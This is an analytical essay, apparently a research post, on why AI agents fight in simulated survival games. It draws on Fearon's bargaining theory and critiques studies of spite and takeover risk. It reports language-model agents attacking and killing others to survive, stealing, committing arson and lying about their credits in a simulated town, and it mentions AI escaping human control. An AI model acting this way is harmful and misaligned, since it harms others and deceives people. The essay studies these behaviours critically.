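Zero-sum duels can't show whether an agent attacks as a means to an end or from an aggressive disposition, because whatever hurts the opponent also helps the attacker. Sumo isn't quite zero-sum, since both fighters lose 1,000 points in a draw. A wrestler that is certain to lose could drag the match out to a draw and lower its opponent's score by 2,000 points without lowering its own. But discounting gives a wrestler without an aggressive disposition a reason to do the same, because a later penalty counts for less.

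### How training might produce real spite

Rank-seeking could still turn into spite. Macé and colleagues argue that if training selects whichever agent has the highest score, harming the others raises an agent's chance of selection, so a motive to do harm is a direct proxy for success. Their argument concerns selection among the agents themselves, not just the prizes their designers hope to win. The evolutionary process in capture-the-flag selected for relative performance in this way, because it copied agents that won more often.

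They describe three other ways an agent could become spiteful. It may imitate vengeful people or infer spiteful preferences from them. Its tendency to punish may spread beyond the cases where punishment is useful. Or spite may serve as a commitment device, since others give way to an agent they expect to fight no matter how much it is harmed.

The last route is weaker in simulated arenas, because agents there see each other's positions and perhaps health, but not motives. A footnote to *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* cites game-theoretic work in which selection does not favour such preferences if others can't observe them. Agents may still learn over many episodes that a certain kind of opponent always retaliates, which could have much the same effect as observing its preferences.

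One reader of the post asked how spite could be an end in itself if it is also a commitment device, since harming others to get one's way looks instrumental. The same reader found an answer in the models the post cites, where each agent pursues its own preferences and selection favours the useful ones. An agent can then want harm as an end in itself, but it has that preference because the preference was useful. Another reply suggests that spite may begin as a means and become intrinsic through training. On this view, a trained agent can attack out of disposition, even though training instilled that disposition because attacking served the training objective.

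In a further reply, one commenter argues that the evolution of human spite is relevant only to AI systems whose training includes a phase of competition between agents. Simulated fighters are trained this way. Another commenter notes that spite in people correlates strongly with psychopathy (0.74) and with sadism and Machiavellianism (0.59 each), and suspects that these traits might also occur together in AI systems. This guess is based on human questionnaires, and these simulations provide no data on it.

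Macé and colleagues suggest making spite less likely by selecting agents on absolute performance, rewarding them for benefiting others, and replacing zero-sum training games with tasks that teach the same skills. They also say that good tests for spite do not yet exist. Testing is difficult partly because an agent may have sound reasons to punish attackers, so a single costly act of retaliation is weak evidence of spite.

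The threat of unlimited retaliation can also be so effective that no agent ever attacks. The retaliation then never occurs during training, so training cannot correct a response that is far too harsh, and counting attacks would not reveal it. Macé and colleagues propose searching for situations that provoke conflict. In Neural MMO, this might mean having a scripted agent hit a trained one once, retreat and stay away. If the trained agent abandoned its food to pursue an attacker that was no longer a threat, that would be some evidence of vengefulness, provided it did not also chase agents that had never hit it.

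## What these simulations can show about advanced AI systems

Even if further tests showed that simulated fighters attack only as a means to an end, more capable AI systems might behave differently because they could have options that these fighters lack. The most important is probably making a deal. Two agents beside a patch of apples can pick apples or fire at each other, but they can't agree to take half each and enforce the agreement.

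### Why rivals fight when they could bargain

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats war between states as a puzzle. Fighting destroys lives and resources, so whatever the result of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that result beforehand.

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole amount. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives them more than $30. In general, if side A would win with probability $p$, and fighting costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$ as fractions of the stake, both prefer peace when A's share $x$ satisfies

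$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B$$

This range is as wide as the two costs combined, so some acceptable deal exists whenever fighting costs anything. The result assumes that the sides can divide the stake, that neither likes all-or-nothing gambles, and that there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides disagree about it.

The attack condition for Neural MMO compares attacking a rival with leaving it alone. Agents that could bargain would also have to consider the best deal on offer, which may be better than attacking even when attacking is better than doing nothing.

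Fearon gives two main reasons why rational sides might fail to reach such a deal. The first is private information. If both sides are sure they would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much. They can't settle who would win just by talking, because each benefits from exaggerating its strength. The second is a commitment problem, in which a good deal exists but one side would later have a reason to break it.

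Fearon also considers whether sides fight because they can't divide what is at stake, such as a throne. He finds this explanation less convincing because they could pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Drawing lots works only if the loser accepts the result, so it can lead to the same commitment problem.

### How well the assumptions of survival games fit

Most of the simulated worlds have no binding agreements and no outside authority to enforce them. Fearon illustrates the resulting problem with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other to keep the peace. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

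Two neighbours in the 2019 Neural MMO would be in much the same position even if they had the option to hold fire. Let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and $p_s$ its chance if B does. Without enforcement, a peaceful deal can last only if

$$p_f - p_s < c_A + c_B$$

If the first melee hit always decides the fight, the left side is 1. Agents lose almost nothing by attacking, so the right side is close to 0. Each agent would hold back only if it got the entire stake. In Gathering, by contrast, a tagged agent returns and can fire back, so agents could in principle keep a truce by threatening to retaliate.

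Whether AI systems resemble the gunslingers depends partly on whether one could destroy another in a single strike. A system with backups in several places is more like an agent that respawns. Commercial systems are also subject to outside authority, since their operators can shut them down and courts can punish the operators. The assumption that no such authority exists better fits systems that belong to rival states or have escaped human control.

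*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable and far-sighted AI will confront humans unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. Survival games leave out such institutions. The paper doesn't cover conflict among several AI systems, so its conclusion can't be extended to that case.

Many of the simulated fighters also can't talk to each other, which probably makes them fight more, but perhaps not by much. In Fearon's model, an announcement gives no information if a side loses nothing by making it, because a weak side would make the same announcement as a strong one. A convincing signal has to involve a sacrifice that a weak side would be unwilling to make. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, but it also raises the risk of war. AI systems might do better by letting each other inspect their code, though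 each would have to prove that it runs the code it shows.

Attackers lose little in most of these games. A shot in Gathering takes one step, while an attack by a real AI system might destroy what it wanted to take or lead its operators to shut it down. Peace is easier to reach when both sides would lose more by fighting. In Fearon's example, if war costs each side $5, only splits between $45 and $55 are better for both than fighting, but if it costs each side $40, any split between $10 and $90 is better for both. Some attacks between computer systems might also carry little risk for the attacker, so this difference between the games and real systems may not always hold.

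Many survival worlds have a largely fixed supply of resources, whereas capable systems might increase it by building or trading. That gives them more to gain from peace, but growth can also create conflict by changing who is stronger. Suppose the stake is worth 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.9, so holding it forever is worth 10. Side B has a 70% chance of winning a war now, but only a 40% chance from the next period on. War reduces each side's payoff by 2.

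If B attacks now, it can expect 7 − 2 = 5. If it waits, the most A can offer is everything for one period. After that, A will be strong enough to demand 80% of the stake, which leaves B with a total of 2.8. B should therefore attack. A permanent split of 55% for B and 45% for A would be better for both, but A can't commit to keeping it once A is stronger. Fearon calls this *preventive war*, and points out that B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, not because it expects an invasion. AI systems whose abilities grow at different speeds could face the same problem.

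The last assumption is that agents care only about survival or rank, but designers may train an AI system to value people's interests too. In a two-player contest where only rank counts, no deal can make both players better off, so Fearon's puzzle doesn't arise, and such contests are poor models of disputes in which both sides can lose.

### When capable systems might still fight

Clifton, who also worked on the analysis of spite, has written with colleagues about conflict between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across most kinds of task. They give two broad reasons why such systems might fight. There may be no outcome they all prefer to fighting, as could happen if some were spiteful. Or they may be capable enough to fight but not to avoid a fight that leaves them all worse off.

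Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that *intent alignment*, meaning that a system tries to do what its overseers want, would not be enough to prevent conflict that human overseers don't want. Such a system may still lack the skills to cooperate, or may misunderstand what its overseers would want from a negotiation.

Survival games can't show how likely the second possibility is. Their designers give agents the means to fight but usually no means to negotiate, so a high kill rate doesn't show whether more capable systems would find a way to avoid killing.

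### Language models with the option to kill

Language-model agents are a closer comparison to advanced AI systems, because they can talk and have general training before they enter the simulation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami placed such agents on a 30 × 30 grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy to stay put and 2 to move, gains 50 from a food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also send messages, share energy, attack, or use 150 units to reproduce.

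The researchers didn't tell the agents to survive, but they did tell them they could "attack and kill other agents" nearby to get their energy, and the form that agents filled in every turn had a line for naming a target.

In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In a separate test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure and warned them that the path crossed deadly poison. The "game" column shows attacks when the instructions also called the agent a player in a simulation game.

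| Model | Attacked | Attacked ("game") | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

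The paper's summary gives attack rates of over 80% "in the strongest models", but only GPT-4o attacked that often. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, so the results don't show that stronger models are more aggressive.

The two-agent test also gives agents unusually little reason to avoid fighting. Two agents that stay still live about 20 steps each, or 40 in total, which is about how long one agent lives if it kills the other and takes all its energy. The instructions list no energy cost for attacking, so the cost of fighting in Fearon's model is zero, and no split of the energy is better for both agents than fighting.

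"Survival instinct" may be the wrong name for what the test measured, because the term seems to combine at least two separate tendencies. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials, apparently to stay alive, yet always walked into the poison when told to. GPT-4.1-mini never attacked but usually avoided the poison. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends examining whether concepts taken from human life are valid in simulations like these.

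In a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, mostly when they were sharing less.

### Crime and death in a simulated town

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ten language-model agents live in a simulated town for up to 15 days. Their energy constantly falls, and they need credits to restore it. They can talk, pay each other, pass laws, punch, steal credits and burn buildings, although the rules forbid violence, theft and arson.

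The researchers ran the town separately with ten copies of each of four models, then once with a mixture of models. The crime counts below are the company's figures, as reported by Desmarais in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*.

| Agents | Crimes | Alive after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | more than 680 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |
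| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within 4 days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) |

No agents died in the town with the most crime, while all of GPT-5-mini's agents died in a town with almost no crime because they failed to do what they needed to survive. Agents can't kill each other directly. They die when their energy runs out or when the others vote to remove them, so the number of deaths is not a count of killings. Theft can kill indirectly by taking the credits an agent needs for energy, which may have contributed to the deaths in Grok's town.

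Grok's town had fewer crimes than Gemini's mainly because it didn't last as long. Akkil and colleagues found that crimes made up 4.6% of Grok's actions and 5.3% of Gemini's. The news site Verdict reported that the Gemini agents' crimes included 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts.

The mixed town suggests that an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours. Two Gemini agents committed about nine-tenths of the crimes there. One of them twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent. Kade then threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice, though it had broken no rules in the all-Claude town. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", when an agent's conduct shifts with the norms around it.

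Nobody had burned Kade's home in the all-Claude town, so Kade may have been just as ready to retaliate there but never had a reason to. Only 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed town were crimes. Peaceful neighbours may have influenced them, but Grok played only three of the ten characters there, and the characters had different instructions.

Both of Fearon's main problems seem to appear in these towns. Agents could talk, but this didn't give them reliable information about each other. Some claimed to have no credits left and begged for more while holding unspent ones. The researchers checked the credit records and confirmed 18 such claims in the all-Claude town, the most in any town, though several were the same claim repeated to different agents.

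Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades across all five towns. This may be because nothing enforced such deals, though agents could also have rejected or forgotten the offers.

Emergence AI, an enterprise AI startup (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*), built the platform and ran the study itself. The news reports repeat its figures, so they aren't independent checks. The figures also don't fully agree, since the paper's breakdown by agent gives 237 crimes in the mixed town instead of 352. The company says it has released its instructions and activity logs, which would let others recount the crimes.

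### Role-play, suggestive menus and small samples

A sceptic could argue that these models are acting out human stories. Their training text includes many stories of people fighting over the last supplies, and two starving agents on a grid are in a very similar situation. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to survival-oriented reasoning in human writing, and leave open whether the agents have formed goals or are only matching patterns.

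An agent acting out an attack with real tools could do as much damage as one with a real motive, but the source of the behaviour still matters for predicting it. An agent with a stable goal should pursue it however someone describes the situation, while one that follows a story may change its behaviour when the story changes. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% after the researchers added one sentence about a game, which fits role-play better than a stable drive to survive.

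The instructions may also encourage violence. The agents in the grid had to consider on every turn whom to attack, which strongly suggests that attacking is normal. The instructions for the town arguably encouraged violence more. Agents had to keep up their "influence", and punching or intimidating others was one way to do so, though the instructions also described physical violence as criminal. The description of the arson tool mentioned characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The designers also told one character to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontations.

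Masumori and Ikegami reply that replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" produced similar behaviour. Five of their eight models never attacked in the two-agent test despite having the same menu of actions, so the menu alone doesn't make every model attack. But the models that did attack might not have done so without it. Researchers could test this by leaving attacks out of the instructions and letting agents discover them.

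Akkil and colleagues treat a high crime count in one simulated town, when every town has the same rules, as evidence that the model is responsible rather than the environment. The comparison does show that the choice of model matters, but it can't rule out an effect of the environment, because every town also had the same suggestive instructions. Running the Gemini town again so that agents gain no influence by punching would help to separate the two effects.

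Small samples are a further limitation. Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many two-agent trials they ran, but every rate they report is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests six trials for each model and wording. Five attacks in six trials are compatible with a true attack rate anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%, and zero attacks in six with a rate as high as 46%. Even a difference as large as GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the wording had no effect.

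Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the broad pattern was consistent, but their published figures come from one representative run of each. Ten agents in one town are not ten independent tests, because a single arson can start a feud involving several of them. The researchers also used cheaper models instead of each company's best, and say their results are not a ranking of models.

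### From what can happen to what will happen

In Gathering, learning agents started attacking without any reward for it, and in simulation trials the language model GPT-4o chose to kill without any instruction to fight or survive. These results are good evidence that AI systems can attack without being told to, but they don't show how common such attacks would be elsewhere.

Simulations are better suited to finding out which rules change behaviour, because researchers can change one rule and keep the others the same. The effect of longer time-outs in Gathering, for example, probably doesn't depend on the reward being apples. It is reasonable to expect an effect in the same direction wherever removing a rival brings a similar benefit, but there is much less reason to expect it to be the same size.

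Researchers would probably learn the most about advanced AI by changing the rules that prevent bargaining. In the energy grid, they could make each attack use 10 units of energy, so that agents save energy by keeping the peace, and then let two agents sign a pact not to attack. If agents fight mainly because they cannot commit to peace, a pact that the simulation enforces should reduce attacks more than one that either agent can break. Hiding each agent's energy level from the other would test the effect of private information. These experiments would still be about language models in a grid, but commitment problems and private information could also matter outside it.

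Forecasting how deployed systems will behave needs much more evidence. An attack rate in one of these simulations depends on the model, the wording, the available actions and the rules, any of which might differ after deployment. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a town's first week may be enough to predict how it will end, but they noticed this pattern after seeing the outcomes. To test it, researchers would need to predict the outcomes of new runs from their first week.

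Before treating accurate predictions about simulated towns as forecasts of conflict between deployed AI systems, researchers would need to show that models that attack more in simulations also do more harm in realistic tasks with real tools. A policy trained to fight in Neural MMO can't be tested this way because it can't act in any other environment.
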